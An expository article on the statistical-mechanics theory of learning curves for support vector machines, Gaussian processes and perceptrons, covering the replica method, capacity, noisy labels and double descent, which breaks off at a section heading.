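# Statistical mechanics of support vector machines and Gaussian processes: what it predicts about generalisation

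## Learning curves, kernel machines and the replica method

The statistical mechanics of learning applies methods from the physics of disordered materials to machines that learn from examples. Physicists developed these methods for spin glasses, magnets whose atoms interact through couplings that are random but fixed. Nobody can follow every atom in such a magnet, but many of its bulk properties are nearly the same whichever random couplings it has. In the late 1980s Elizabeth Gardner applied this idea to learning, with the machine's adjustable weights in place of the atoms and the training examples in place of the random couplings. Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, call this a key conceptual advance. Theorists can use this approach to predict how well a machine will do on new inputs after a given number of examples.

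Kernel machines suit the approach well because they can represent strongly nonlinear rules, yet training them is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global one. The two most important kinds here are the support vector machine, which sorts inputs into two classes, and Gaussian process regression, which predicts a number.

### Typical and worst cases

Suppose a learning algorithm receives n examples, each a pair of an input x and an output y, drawn independently from one distribution. Its generalisation error is the expected error on a new pair from that distribution, measured by the probability of misclassification for a classifier and the mean squared error for regression. This error depends on which examples the algorithm received, and averaging it over all training sets of size n gives the learning curve ε(n). Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, distinguish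 it from the training curve, which plots error against the number of optimisation steps and is often also called a learning curve. For Bayesian learners, which start from a probability distribution over possible rules, they define a version that also averages over the rules, which most theory on Gaussian processes uses. They also collect cases in which more data makes the average error worse.

Classical learning theory seeks guarantees that hold for every distribution. Its central quantity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers, the largest number of points that the class can label in all possible ways. For hyperplanes through the origin in d dimensions, it equals d. If the class contains a perfect classifier, the best possible algorithm has an error of order (VC dimension)/n on its worst distribution, as Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) recount in *A Theory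 of Universal Learning*. The worst distribution may change with n, so the 1/n law is an upper envelope over many learning curves, each of which can fall much faster. With finitely many candidate classifiers, for instance, the error on any fixed distribution falls exponentially. *A Theory of Universal Learning* proves that when the distribution stays fixed as n grows, the optimal rate for a class of three or more classifiers is either exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

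In the statistical mechanics approach, the theorist fixes both the input distribution and the rule behind the labels, then computes the error that a typical training set produces. In the usual teacher–student set-up, a teacher, often a machine with random weights, labels random inputs, and a student has to reproduce the teacher's rule from these examples alone. The calculation becomes tractable in the thermodynamic limit, where the input dimension d and the number of examples n grow together at a fixed load, for instance α = n/d. In that limit, random differences between training sets stop affecting the error, so the typical error equals the average error.

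*Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues, 2019) compares worst-case and typical-case analysis for linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs. The worst-case analysis uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels and bounds the gap between training error and generalisation error. Linear classifiers can fit about 2d random labels perfectly, so the complexity stays at its maximum of 1 up to α = 2, and the bound excludes nothing in that range. Beyond it the complexity falls as α^(−1/2), while the error of a student that learns from a linear teacher falls much faster, as 1/α. The bound is loose because it has to cover labels that follow no rule. The typical-case result is sharper, but it holds only for the input distribution and the teacher that the theorist assumed.

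### Support vector machines

A perceptron classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum, sign(w·x), so its decision boundary is always flat. Vapnik and his collaborators removed this limit in the 1990s with the support vector machine, which maps the input to a longer feature vector ψ(x) and separates the feature vectors with a hyperplane, giving the output sign(w·ψ(x)). If the features include all products of two different input components, the boundary in the original space can be a quadratic surface. An input with d = 200 components has 19,900 such products, in addition to the components themselves. In *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks*, Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky point out that so many weights may be hard to store and train, and may lead to overfitting when they far outnumber the examples.

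The choice of hyperplane meets both. Of all the hyperplanes that separate the training examples without error, the hard-margin machine takes the one with the largest margin, the distance to the nearest example. Rescaling w does not move the hyperplane, so one can fix the scale by demanding y_μ w·ψ(x_μ) ≥ 1 for every example μ, where y_μ = ±1 is its label. The margin is then 1/|w|, and training means:

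minimise ½|w|² subject to y_μ w·ψ(x_μ) ≥ 1 for μ = 1, …, n.

This problem is convex and has a single solution, which takes the form

w = Σ_μ a_μ y_μ ψ(x_μ), with a_μ ≥ 0.

The coefficient a_μ can be nonzero only for examples that lie exactly at the margin, where the constraint holds with equality. These examples are the support vectors. The machine has at most n coefficients to adjust, however long the feature vector is.

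Support vectors also give a limit on the generalisation error, by a short argument that Dietrich and colleagues credit to Vapnik. Leave one of the n examples out, train on the other n − 1, and test on the one left out. If that example was not a support vector, its constraint played no part in fixing the solution. The hyperplane stays where it was and the example still gets its correct label. Mistakes can therefore fall only on support vectors. But the average rate of mistakes in this exercise is just the generalisation error after n − 1 examples, which gives

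ε(n − 1) ≤ (expected number of support vectors among n examples) / n.

A machine with thousands of weights can therefore generalise well, provided few examples lie at the margin. The bound is crude, and the true error can fall much faster than the fraction of support vectors.

The computation can be done without the long feature vector. Substituting the expansion of w gives w·ψ(x) = Σ_μ a_μ y_μ K(x, x_μ), where the kernel K(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′) is the inner product of two feature vectors. The length |w| also depends on the features only through K. One can therefore choose a kernel directly, without specifying the features, even when there are infinitely many. Any symmetric function can serve as a kernel if its matrix of values on any set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues.

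### The modes of a kernel

To predict a learning curve, the theorist does need the features, in a convenient form. Mercer's theorem supplies it, as a continuous version of diagonalising a symmetric matrix:

K(x, x′) = Σ_i λ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x′).

The eigenvalues λ_i are non-negative. The eigenfunctions φ_i, or modes, are orthonormal under the input distribution, meaning that the average of φ_i(x)φ_j(x) over inputs is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The same kernel therefore has different modes under different input distributions. The features of the machine are ψ_i = √λ_i φ_i, and every function it can represent has the form f(x) = Σ_i w_i √λ_i φ_i(x). A mode with a small eigenvalue needs a large weight to contribute much to f, and minimising |w|² discourages large weights. The kernel therefore biases the machine towards functions made up mainly of modes with large eigenvalues.

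An example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, shows the decomposition in full. Take a kernel that mixes a linear part, with share c, and a quadratic part:

K(x, x′) = c (x·x′/2) + (1 − c)(x·x′/2)².

Because every squared component equals 1, multiplying out leaves four terms:

K(x, x′) = (1 − c)/2 + (c/2) x₁x₁′ + (c/2) x₂x₂′ + ((1 − c)/2) (x₁x₂)(x₁′x₂′).

The modes are the functions 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. Their eigenvalues are (1 − c)/2, c/2, c/2 and (1 − c)/2, which add up to 1, the value of K(x, x). The modes are orthogonal because the product of any two different modes is +1 on two of the four possible inputs and −1 on the other two, so it averages to zero.

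The pattern also holds for inputs with d binary components and any kernel that depends only on x·x′/d. The modes are then all products of distinct components. Dietrich and colleagues note that a product of j components has an eigenvalue that shrinks as d^(−j), while the number of such products grows as d^j/j!. As d grows, each degree j therefore keeps a fixed share of the kernel's total, spread over more modes with smaller eigenvalues.

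### Gaussian process regression

Gaussian process regression starts with a prior, an assumption made before seeing data, that the unknown function f is random. Its values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, with mean zero and covariance K(x, x′) between f(x) and f(x′). The kernel now sets how similar the outputs at two inputs should be. Sollich and Halees, in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, compare two common choices with a length scale l. The covariance exp(−|x − x′|/l) gives jagged functions that have no derivative anywhere, while exp(−|x − x′|²/2l²) gives infinitely differentiable ones. In terms of modes, f(x) = Σ_i w_i √λ_i φ_i(x), and the prior makes the weights w_i independent Gaussians of variance 1.

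The training outputs are y_μ = f(x_μ) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Write **K** for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) for the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs, **y** for the vector of outputs and I for the identity matrix. Conditioning the prior on the data gives another Gaussian, the posterior, whose mean and variance at x are

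mean: k(x)ᵀ (**K** + σ²I)⁻¹ **y**

variance: K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (**K** + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

The mean is the prediction, and the variance is its expected squared error if the teacher is drawn from the prior and the noise level is correct. With prior variance 1 and σ² = 0.05, a single example lowers the expected error at its own input from 1 to 1 − 1/1.05, or about 0.048, and leaves it almost unchanged at inputs many length scales away. The variance does not depend on the outputs **y**, so ε(n) for a correct prior is an average over input positions alone. That average is still hard to compute because the inverse matrix depends on all the training inputs together.

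The posterior mean coincides with the solution of kernel ridge regression, a method without any probabilistic prior, which minimises

Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ))² + δ Σ_i w_i².

The ridge δ penalises large functions, and when it equals the noise variance σ², ridge regression makes the same predictions as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process. The posterior probability of a set of weights is proportional to exp(−Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ))²/2σ² − Σ_i w_i²/2). The most probable weights minimise the sum in the exponent, and multiplying that sum by 2σ² gives the ridge cost with δ = σ². The posterior is Gaussian, so these weights are also its mean. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) derives the general result from the explicit formulas, with σ²/n in place of σ² because it averages the squared errors rather than summing them. A learning curve for ridge regression is therefore also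 a learning curve for a Gaussian process whose prior may be wrong.

### The replica method

The replica method turns these definitions into predictions. It begins with a quantity from thermal physics. Let E(w) be the training cost of a student with weights w, and let β be an inverse temperature. The partition function is

Z = ∫ dw exp(−β E(w)).

The partition function integrates over all possible students w and gives the most weight to those with low cost E(w). For the hard-margin machine, E(w) = ½|w|², and the integral runs only over students that satisfy all n constraints. In the zero-temperature limit, β → ∞, the trained machine dominates the integral. For a Gaussian process, one can choose E(w) so that exp(−E(w)) is proportional to the posterior, and the relevant value is then β = 1.

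Z depends on the training set, and the right quantity to average over training sets is log Z. Scardecchia (2025) explains in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* that Z fluctuates exponentially in the size of the system, while log Z grows only in proportion to the size and usually settles close to its mean, a property called self-averaging. Suppose Z is e^d for nearly all training sets but e^(3d) for a fraction e^(−d) of them. The average of Z is then about e^(2d), which almost no training set produces, while the average of log Z is about d, its typical value.

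Averaging a logarithm directly is hard. The replica method replaces it with an average of powers, by the identity

⟨log Z⟩ = lim (s → 0) (1/s) log ⟨Z^s⟩,

where the brackets denote the average over training sets. When s is a whole number, Z^s is the partition function of s copies of the student, the replicas, all trained on the same data. Their weights w^1, …, w^s are independent as long as the data stay fixed. Once the average over data is taken inside the integral, the replicas become coupled, because students that share a training set tend to resemble one another.

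Notation varies between papers. Advani and colleagues write n for the number of replicas, P for the number of examples and N for the dimension. Dietrich and colleagues also write N for the dimension, but use m for the number of examples, κ for the margin and d for the linear share of a kernel. Sollich and Halees write C for the kernel.

The average over data is feasible because it runs over one example at a time. On a random input, the output of replica a is a sum over many modes, f_a(x) = Σ_i w_i^a √λ_i φ_i(x), and in high dimension the theory treats such sums as Gaussian variables. A set of Gaussian variables with mean zero has no properties beyond its covariances, which here are

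The overlap between two students a and b is Q_ab = Σ_i λ_i w_i^a w_i^b, and the overlap between student a and a teacher with weights B_i is R_a = Σ_i λ_i w_i^a B_i.

These overlaps are the order parameters. Thousands of weights have dropped out in favour of a small matrix. For a classifier the overlap with the teacher also fixes the generalisation error. Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability (1/π) arccos ρ, so

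ε = (1/π) arccos(R/√(QT)),

where Q is the student's overlap with itself and T = Σ_i λ_i B_i² is the teacher's.

What remains is an integral over the overlaps, of the form

⟨Z^s⟩ = ∫ dQ dR exp{d [S(Q, R) + α G(Q, R)]}.

The entropy S counts the sets of students with the given overlaps and favours students that differ, while G measures how well such students fit one example and favours students that agree. For large d, the integrand peaks so sharply that the integral can be replaced by the integrand's value at the peak. This saddle-point step yields equations for the order parameters. For kernel machines with features beyond linear ones, the number of examples can be scaled by a power of d instead of d itself.

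Taking the limit s → 0 requires a formula in which s is a continuous variable, because a matrix with s rows is defined only when s is a positive integer. The simplest way to get one is to assume replica symmetry, meaning that every pair of distinct replicas has the same overlap, Q_ab = q, and every replica has the same overlap R with the teacher. The formula then contains s explicitly, so s can go to zero.

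Gardner's own problem shows the machinery at work. How many random labels can a perceptron with d weights fit? There is no teacher, so q is the only order parameter, and the logarithm of the volume of perfect students, divided by d, is the extremum over q of

α ⟨log Φ(z √(q/(1 − q)))⟩ + ½ log(1 − q) + q/(2(1 − q)),

with Φ the cumulative Gaussian distribution and the brackets an average over a standard Gaussian z. As α grows, the perfect students crowd together and q approaches 1. Near q = 1 the first term behaves, up to a constant, as −α/(4(1 − q)) + (α/4) log(1 − q). Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero then gives 1 − q ≈ ½(1 − α/2) for α just below 2, so the volume shrinks to nothing at α = 2. That is the capacity of 2d labels, which mathematicians have also established rigorously.

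The support vector machine requires one more limit, β → ∞, in which all replicas converge to the single trained solution. The difference between a student's overlap with itself and its overlap with another replica then vanishes as 1/β, so the product of β and this difference, χ, stays finite. Dietrich and colleagues obtain equations for three numbers, q, R and χ, and solving them at each load gives the learning curve.

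### Convexity and the unproven steps

Replica symmetry assumes that every pair of distinct replicas has the same overlap. According to Advani and colleagues, the overlaps between replicas mirror those between students drawn at random from the low-cost region for a single training set. A single overlap value means that this region is one valley, while several values mean that it has several valleys, with one typical overlap inside a valley and another between valleys. A convex cost has only one valley, and the students that satisfy a set of linear constraints form a single convex region. Dietrich and colleagues therefore expect replica symmetry to hold exactly for support vector machines.

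*Strong replica symmetry for high-dimensional disordered log-concave Gibbs measures* (Barbier, Panchenko and Sáenz, 2020) partly supports this reasoning. It proves that overlaps concentrate on a single value for a broad class of convex costs. The conditions include bounded variables, a twice-differentiable cost and a model whose statistics stay the same when its coordinates are swapped. A hard-margin machine with unequal eigenvalues meets none of these as it stands, so the theorem makes the assumption credible there but does not prove it.

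Replica symmetry can fail badly without convexity. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the standard spin glass, it leads to a negative entropy at low temperature, which is impossible for a system with discrete configurations. Abbara and colleagues give an example closer to learning, a perceptron that minimises its number of mistakes on more random labels than it can fit. Replica symmetry predicts that the Rademacher complexity falls as α^(−1/3). The proven rate in learning theory is α^(−1/2), and a calculation that allows two overlap values instead of one recovers that exponent.

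Other steps lack a general proof even for convex training. The identity for ⟨log Z⟩ needs s near zero, but the calculation covers only whole numbers, and a function's values at whole numbers do not determine its values in between. The calculation also takes d → ∞ before s → 0, whereas the identity requires the reverse order. *Statistical Inference in Classification of High-dimensional Gaussian Mixture* (2024), which treats margin classifiers, further assumes that the limits of large dimension and zero temperature exist and can be interchanged. For kernels, the calculation also treats the outputs as Gaussian, although the modes can be strongly dependent. For example, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ are uncorrelated, but any two determine the third.

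According to Scardecchia, practitioners check whether the saddle point is stable against solutions that break the symmetry, whether the results obey physical constraints, and whether simulations agree. The cavity method provides an independent derivation. It works out how a large system responds when one adds a single variable or example, and it reaches the same equations without replicas. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) uses it to rederive several classical results in a few lines each. Rigorous proofs now cover much of the theory for convex problems. In *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) extended these proofs to some non-convex costs, for linear models with Gaussian inputs, and found the replica-symmetric formulas correct wherever the physicists' stability condition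 holds.

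## The perceptron as the reference case

A perceptron with output sign(w·x) is a support vector machine without the nonlinear features. Physicists solved it before support vector machines existed, and its learning curves are the natural baseline for comparing kernel machines. In this section the inputs have d independent Gaussian components of mean 0 and variance 1, and the load is α = n/d.

### Fitting random labels

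Gardner's theory, which gave the capacity of 2d random labels, also covers a stricter demand, that every example lie on its correct side at a distance of at least m from the hyperplane. For |w| = 1, the largest load that permits this is

α(m) = 1/⟨(z + m)₊²⟩,

where z is a standard Gaussian variable and the subscript + turns negative values into zero. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) obtains the formula in the same way as for m = 0, by letting the overlap q between students go to 1. At m = 0 the average is ½, which gives back the capacity of 2. At m = 1 the average is 1.92, so the perceptron can fit only 0.52d labels. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (2013) proves that the replica value is an upper bound for every m and exact for part of the range.

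Thomas Cover had already found the factor of 2 by counting. Hyperplanes through the origin can label n points in general position in 2 Σ_k C(n − 1, k) ways, where k runs from 0 to d − 1 and C is the binomial coefficient. At n = 2d this is half of all 2ⁿ labellings. For four points in a plane, for example, it is 8 of 16. The share drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a range of loads around 2 that narrows as d grows.

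A perceptron at capacity is also fragile. Buhot and Gordon (1998) note in *Learning properties of Support Vector Machines* that half of the training examples then lie exactly on the hyperplane, so the slightest disturbance of the inputs misclassifies at least a quarter of the examples. The perceptron's error on new inputs is ½ at every load, because random labels contain no rule to learn.

### Learning a linear rule

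When a teacher perceptron with weights B supplies the labels, y = sign(B·x), at least one student fits every training set, however large. The student's generalisation error ε depends on the angle θ between its weights and B. Student and teacher give different labels only to inputs in the wedges between their hyperplanes, which contain a fraction θ/π of all inputs. This is the formula ε = (1/π) arccos(overlap), because the overlap equals cos θ for weight vectors of length 1. An overlap of 0.9 still gives an error of 14%, and 0.99 gives 4.5%.

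The wedges also explain how fast the error falls. An example can rule out a student at angle θ only if it lands in the wedges, so about nθ of the n examples are informative. Determining d weights takes on the order of d informative examples, so θ shrinks as d/n and the error as 1/α.

The constant depends on which of the remaining students the learner picks. Gibbs learning picks one at random from all those that fit every example. The teacher is one of these students too, and nothing in the data sets it apart, so the overlap R with the teacher equals the overlap q between two random students. The logarithm of the volume of perfect students, divided by d, is then the extremum over q of

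2α⟨Φ(uz) log Φ(uz)⟩ + ½ log(1 − q) + q/2, with u = √(q/(1 − q)).

The extra factor 2Φ(uz), absent for random labels, appears because a label that most students predict is more likely to occur. Near q = 1 the first term approaches −0.72 α√(1 − q). Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero then gives √(1 − q) ≈ 1.39/α. For small angles q ≈ 1 − θ²/2, so θ ≈ 1.96/α and the error is 0.625/α.

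The Bayes-optimal learner instead takes a majority vote among all the students that fit. In high dimension this vote agrees with the perceptron whose weight vector is the average of the students' weight vectors. This average has squared length q, and its inner product with the teacher is also q, so the cosine of the angle between them is q/√q = √q. For q = 0.9 the vote lowers the error from 14% to 10%. As q approaches 1, the average's angle to the teacher is smaller than a single student's by a factor approaching √2, so the coefficient 0.625 falls to 0.625/√2 = 0.442. *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991) finds the same factor when the labels are noisy.

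The maximum-margin student lies between the two, with an error of 0.5005/α according to Buhot and Gordon. It maximises its distance from the nearest constraint, so it lies deeper inside the set of perfect students than a random member does.

| Learner | Error for large α | Error at α = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs | 0.625/α | 3.1% |
| Maximum margin | 0.5005/α | 2.5% |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.442/α | 2.2% |

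Buhot and Gordon also find that a fraction 0.952/α of the examples are support vectors, so there are slightly fewer than d of them. Vapnik's leave-one-out argument therefore bounds the error at 0.952/α. Unlike the Rademacher bound, this has the right exponent, and its constant is less than twice the true value.

Mathematicians have since confirmed much of this. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) proves the replica formula for the Bayes-optimal error and shows that an efficient message-passing algorithm reaches it at every load when the teacher's weights are Gaussian. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) proves the corresponding formulas for students that minimise a convex loss. The formulas matched simulations at d = 1,000, averaged over 20 training sets, over a wide range of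 loads and ridges. With the ridge tuned, logistic regression came extremely close to the Bayes-optimal error, and the hinge loss of the support vector machine came nearly as close. This is useful in practice because logistic regression is a routine convex problem, while the exact Bayesian vote requires an average over a high-dimensional distribution.

The theory overestimates the error at small d. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* reports that the mean error in finite systems is smaller than predicted.

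The 1/α law depends on weights that can vary continuously. If every weight of teacher and student must be +1 or −1, the student cannot approach the teacher in ever smaller steps, and the Bayes-optimal error drops abruptly to zero at a finite load. That load cannot be below 1, since the teacher's weights contain d bits and each label reveals at most one bit. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* finds such jumps in several non-smooth networks like this one, and an inverse power law in smooth networks.

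### Noisy labels

Suppose that each training label is flipped with probability p. Some flipped examples will lie deep in the wrong half of the space, and beyond a certain load no hyperplane can separate the classes. Gardner's formula extends to this case. Give the student a component of length t along the teacher and a component of length 1 at right angles to it. If v is the teacher's weighted sum, scaled to variance 1, the component along the teacher contributes t·y·v towards the correct side of an example with label y. Separation then fails at the load α_c given by

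1/α_c = min over t of ⟨(z − t y v)₊²⟩.

When p = ½, the labels are random, the best t is 0 and the capacity is again 2. The formula gives α_c ≈ 3.0 for p = 0.1 and α_c ≈ 6.7 for p = 0.01. So if one label in a hundred is wrong, the hard-margin machine has no solution once there are seven examples per dimension.

Past this point a learner has to accept training errors, for example by drawing a student with probability proportional to exp(−β × number of training errors). These are exactly the Bayesian posterior probabilities when β = log((1 − p)/p), which is about 2.2 for p = 0.1. A larger β, meaning a lower temperature, favours students that fit more of the wrong labels. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) studied this effect for a perceptron with noisy examples, where some thermal noise in training can improve generalisation.

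The error still decays as 1/α when labels are flipped with probability p, provided β is chosen correctly. Repeating the calculation above with p = 0.1 gives about 1.30/α for Gibbs learning and 0.92/α for the Bayesian vote, roughly double the noise-free constants. These figures are for ε, the rate of disagreement with the teacher's true labels. The error against noisy test labels is p + (1 − 2p)ε, which never falls below p.

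Noise added to the teacher's weighted sum before the sign is taken slows learning more. Labels near the boundary become almost random, and tilting the student by a small angle θ barely changes their probabilities. The evidence against the tilt therefore grows as nθ² instead of nθ, and the angle shrinks only as α^(−1/2). If the teacher's rule is not linear, the error levels off at that of the best linear student.

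### Linear regression and its peak

Dropping the sign function turns the perceptron into linear regression. The teacher's output is B·x/√d plus noise of variance σ², with |B|² = d so that the noise-free output has variance 1. The student predicts w·x/√d, and its error is the mean squared difference between this prediction and the teacher's noise-free output.

With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many students fit the data exactly. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the one with the smallest |w|, the minimum-norm solution. Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, calculated its error for noise-free examples. This student recovers the part of B in the space spanned by the n training inputs and learns nothing about the rest. A random n-dimensional subspace contains, on average, a fraction α of the squared length of B, so the error is 1 − α. At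 α = 1 the inputs span the whole space and the error reaches zero.

Noise changes the picture completely. Consider the matrix (1/d) Σ_μ x_μ x_μᵀ, whose eigenvalues ν measure how much the training inputs vary along each of its eigenvectors. To fit the data exactly, the student divides by ν, which turns the noise into an error of σ²/ν along that direction. Krogh and Hertz give the density of these eigenvalues for large d, and averaging 1/ν over the nonzero ones yields

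ε = (1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α) for α < 1,

ε = σ²/(α − 1) for α > 1.

When σ² = 0.1, the error starts at 1, falls to 0.53 at α = 0.68, and then grows without limit as α approaches 1. Beyond α = 1 it falls towards zero, but at α = 1.1 it is still 1.0, the same as for a student that always predicts zero.

The cause is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, (1 − √α)². At α = 2 it is 0.17, so the noise in the worst direction grows by a factor of about 6. At α = 0.9 it is 0.0026, and the factor is 380. Near α = 1 there are just enough examples to determine the student, but the data hardly vary in some directions, and the student fits the noise there with very large weights. With fewer examples the student can fit the data with smaller weights, and with more the noise averages out. The same eigenvalue sets the time gradient descent needs to converge, which is of order 1/(1 − √α)² and so also diverges at α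 = 1.

A ridge removes the peak. In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, Krogh and Hertz add the penalty δ|w|² and find an average error along each direction of

(δ² + σ²ν)/(ν + δ)².

Its minimum lies at δ = σ² whatever the value of ν, so one ridge is best for every direction at once. (For a teacher of another size, the best ridge is σ² divided by the mean squared teacher weight.) The noise can then add at most ¼ along any direction, even when ν is tiny. Averaging over the eigenvalues gives

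ε = ½[1 − α − σ² + √((α + σ² − 1)² + 4σ²)],

which falls steadily with α.

| α | Minimum norm, σ² = 0.1 | Best ridge, σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 1 | diverges | 0.27 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The ridge has little effect on the error away from the peak, but at α = 1.1 it cuts the error by more than three quarters. A ridge equal to the noise variance gives the posterior mean of a Gaussian process, so the last column is also the learning curve of Gaussian process regression with a linear kernel and a correct prior.

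Krogh and Hertz also tested weight decay, the neural-network name for a ridge penalty, on a real task. Their network had 40 hidden units and about 8,400 weights, and learnt to pronounce English words from up to 5,000 examples. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 other words, though it reduced the share of wrong phonemes by less. The theory applies to such a network only when the network is treated as linear near a solution, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the formula.

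### Double descent before the name

In 2019 Belkin and colleagues introduced the name "double descent" for error that falls, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit its training data, and falls again. They plotted error against model size at a fixed number of examples. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, replied that the pattern was three decades old. Vallet and colleagues had seen it in 1989 in the learning curves of classifiers trained by minimum-norm regression on labels of ±1, and Opper and colleagues had derived it in 1990. Physicists plotted error against α, which can cross 1 by adding either examples or parameters. In 2000 Duin published curves of error against the number of parameters on real data. Loog and colleagues acknowledge that Belkin and colleagues added evidence of the same shape in two-layer networks and random forests.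 Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still describe the threshold as physicists did, as a phase transition at which the variance of the fitted model diverges.

The classifiers of 1989 had a peak even without wrong labels. A label sign(v) is not a linear function of the teacher's weighted sum v. The best linear fit is √(2/π) v, which leaves a remainder of variance 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, and for a linear student this remainder acts as noise. Putting it into the regression results gives the cosine of the angle between student and teacher:

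cos²θ = 2α(1 − α)/(π − 2α) for α < 1,

cos²θ = 2(α − 1)/(π + 2α − 4) for α > 1.

The misclassification rate θ/π falls to 0.33 near α = 0.6, rises back to ½ at α = 1, which is no better than guessing, and drops to 0.21 at α = 2. For large loads it decays as 0.24/√α, and at α = 20 it is 5.5%, more than twice the maximum-margin error. A ridge penalty flattens the peak at α = 1, but Aubin and colleagues found that squared-error fitting never comes close to the Bayes-optimal error, even with the best penalty.

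The maximum-margin perceptron has no such peak. Regression requires the output to equal ±1 on every example, and at n = d these equations have a single solution, often a very large one. The margin constraints only require y w·x to be at least 1, which examples far from the boundary easily satisfy, so nothing special happens at α = 1. Viering and Loog report that Opper's analysis of the support vector machine in the thermodynamic limit also shows no peak.

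## Support vector machines learning noise-free rules

A perceptron with d weights needs a few times d examples to learn a linear rule. In 1999 Dietrich and colleagues showed that a quadratic support vector machine on inputs with d components learns the linear part of a rule about as quickly, from a number of examples of order d, and needs a number of order d² only for the quadratic part. Counting its weights therefore underestimates what it learns from few examples. With 200 input components it has about 20,000 weights, so the perceptron's ratio of examples to weights would wrongly imply that it learns almost nothing from its first thousand examples.

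### The model

Each input has d components, which are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The kernel is a function of the inner product, K(x, x′) = k(x·x′/d), with no negative eigenvalues and with k(0) = 0, which removes the constant mode for large d. The remaining modes are again the products of distinct components, and each degree j has a fixed share of the kernel. This share, g_j, is the coefficient of u^j in the power series of k(u), and a product of j components has the eigenvalue

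λ_j ≈ j! g_j / d^j.

With the kernel scaled to k(1) = 1, the shares add up to 1.

The standard example is the quadratic kernel k(u) = cu + (1 − c)u², where c is the linear modes' share of the eigenvalue sum. For d = 200 and c = 0.5, each linear mode has the eigenvalue 0.0025. Each product of two components has an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller, 0.000025, but there are about a hundred times as many products as linear modes. Gaussian kernels with a length scale proportional to √d also belong to this family, apart from their constant term, because all binary inputs have the same length.

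The teacher uses the same features as the student, y = sign(Σ_i √λ_i B_i φ_i(x)), with each B_i set to +1 or −1 at random. The sum inside the sign function has variance 1, and the terms of degree j contribute g_j of that variance. The rule's mix of simple and complicated parts therefore matches the kernel's exactly, an assumption that is generous to the student.

### The free energy

One might expect the error to fall only once n is comparable to the total number of weights. Dietrich and colleagues leave this open. They set n = αd^l, where l can be any whole number, and solve the problem separately for each l. The replica calculation again leaves the three order parameters q, R and χ. In the zero-temperature limit, q is the variance of the student's output on new inputs and R is its covariance with the teacher's weighted sum. Writing g_> for the total share of all degrees above l, one has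 to find the extremum of

(α/χ) ⟨Φ(Rz/√(q − R²)) (1 − √q z)₊²⟩ − (1/(2 l!)) [1/(χ − g_>) − 1/g_l] [q − R²/(1 − χ)],

with z a standard Gaussian variable, Φ its cumulative distribution and the subscript + again turning negative values into zero. The generalisation error follows from the solution as ε = (1/π) arccos(R/√q).

In the first term, √q z is the output that the machine would give an example left out of training, multiplied by that example's label. If this is below 1, training has to raise it to 1, and the example becomes a support vector with coefficient (1 − √q z)/χ. So χ measures how strongly an example's coefficient affects its own output. The kernel's eigenvalues appear only in the second term, where they also keep χ from falling below g_>.

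### One degree at a time

At the extremum, the student's average weight on mode i is proportional to

B_i λ_i / (λ_i + τ/n),

where τ stays of order 1 at fixed α. The student has thus learnt a mode well if nλ_i is much larger than τ, and hardly at all if nλ_i is much smaller. For a mode of degree j, nλ_j is of order d^(l−j), which gives three cases when d is large:

- Below degree l, the student's weights equal the teacher's up to one common factor.
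- At degree l, the student's weights are partly right and improve as α grows.
- Above degree l, the student's weights have no overlap with the teacher's.

The weights above degree l are not zero, however, because the machine needs them to fit its training examples. They do not spoil its answers on new inputs, as the kernel matrix shows. For two different inputs, x·x′/d is of order 1/√d, so the quadratic part of the kernel, (1 − c)(x·x′/d)², is of order 1/d. For an input paired with itself, it is 1 − c. On a new input, the quadratic part therefore adds n small terms with essentially random signs to the output. Their sum is of order √n/d, which vanishes when n is much smaller than d². On a training input, there is an extra term (1 − c)a_μ from that example's own coefficient. On the linear scale, the quadratic weights thus correct the output for each training example separately and barely change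 it for new inputs.

Mathematicians later reached the same conclusion. *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (2025) credits El Karoui with showing that, when n is proportional to d, a large family of methods with inner-product kernels can do no more than linear models.

*Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) states that when inputs are uniform on the sphere or the hypercube, kernel methods trained on n examples in d dimensions learn at most a polynomial of degree p if n is between d^p and d^(p+1). *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) calls the ridge regression version of this result, due to Ghorbani and colleagues, the "polynomial approximation barrier". Gaussian processes learn in the same stages, as described below.

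### The plateau of a quadratic machine

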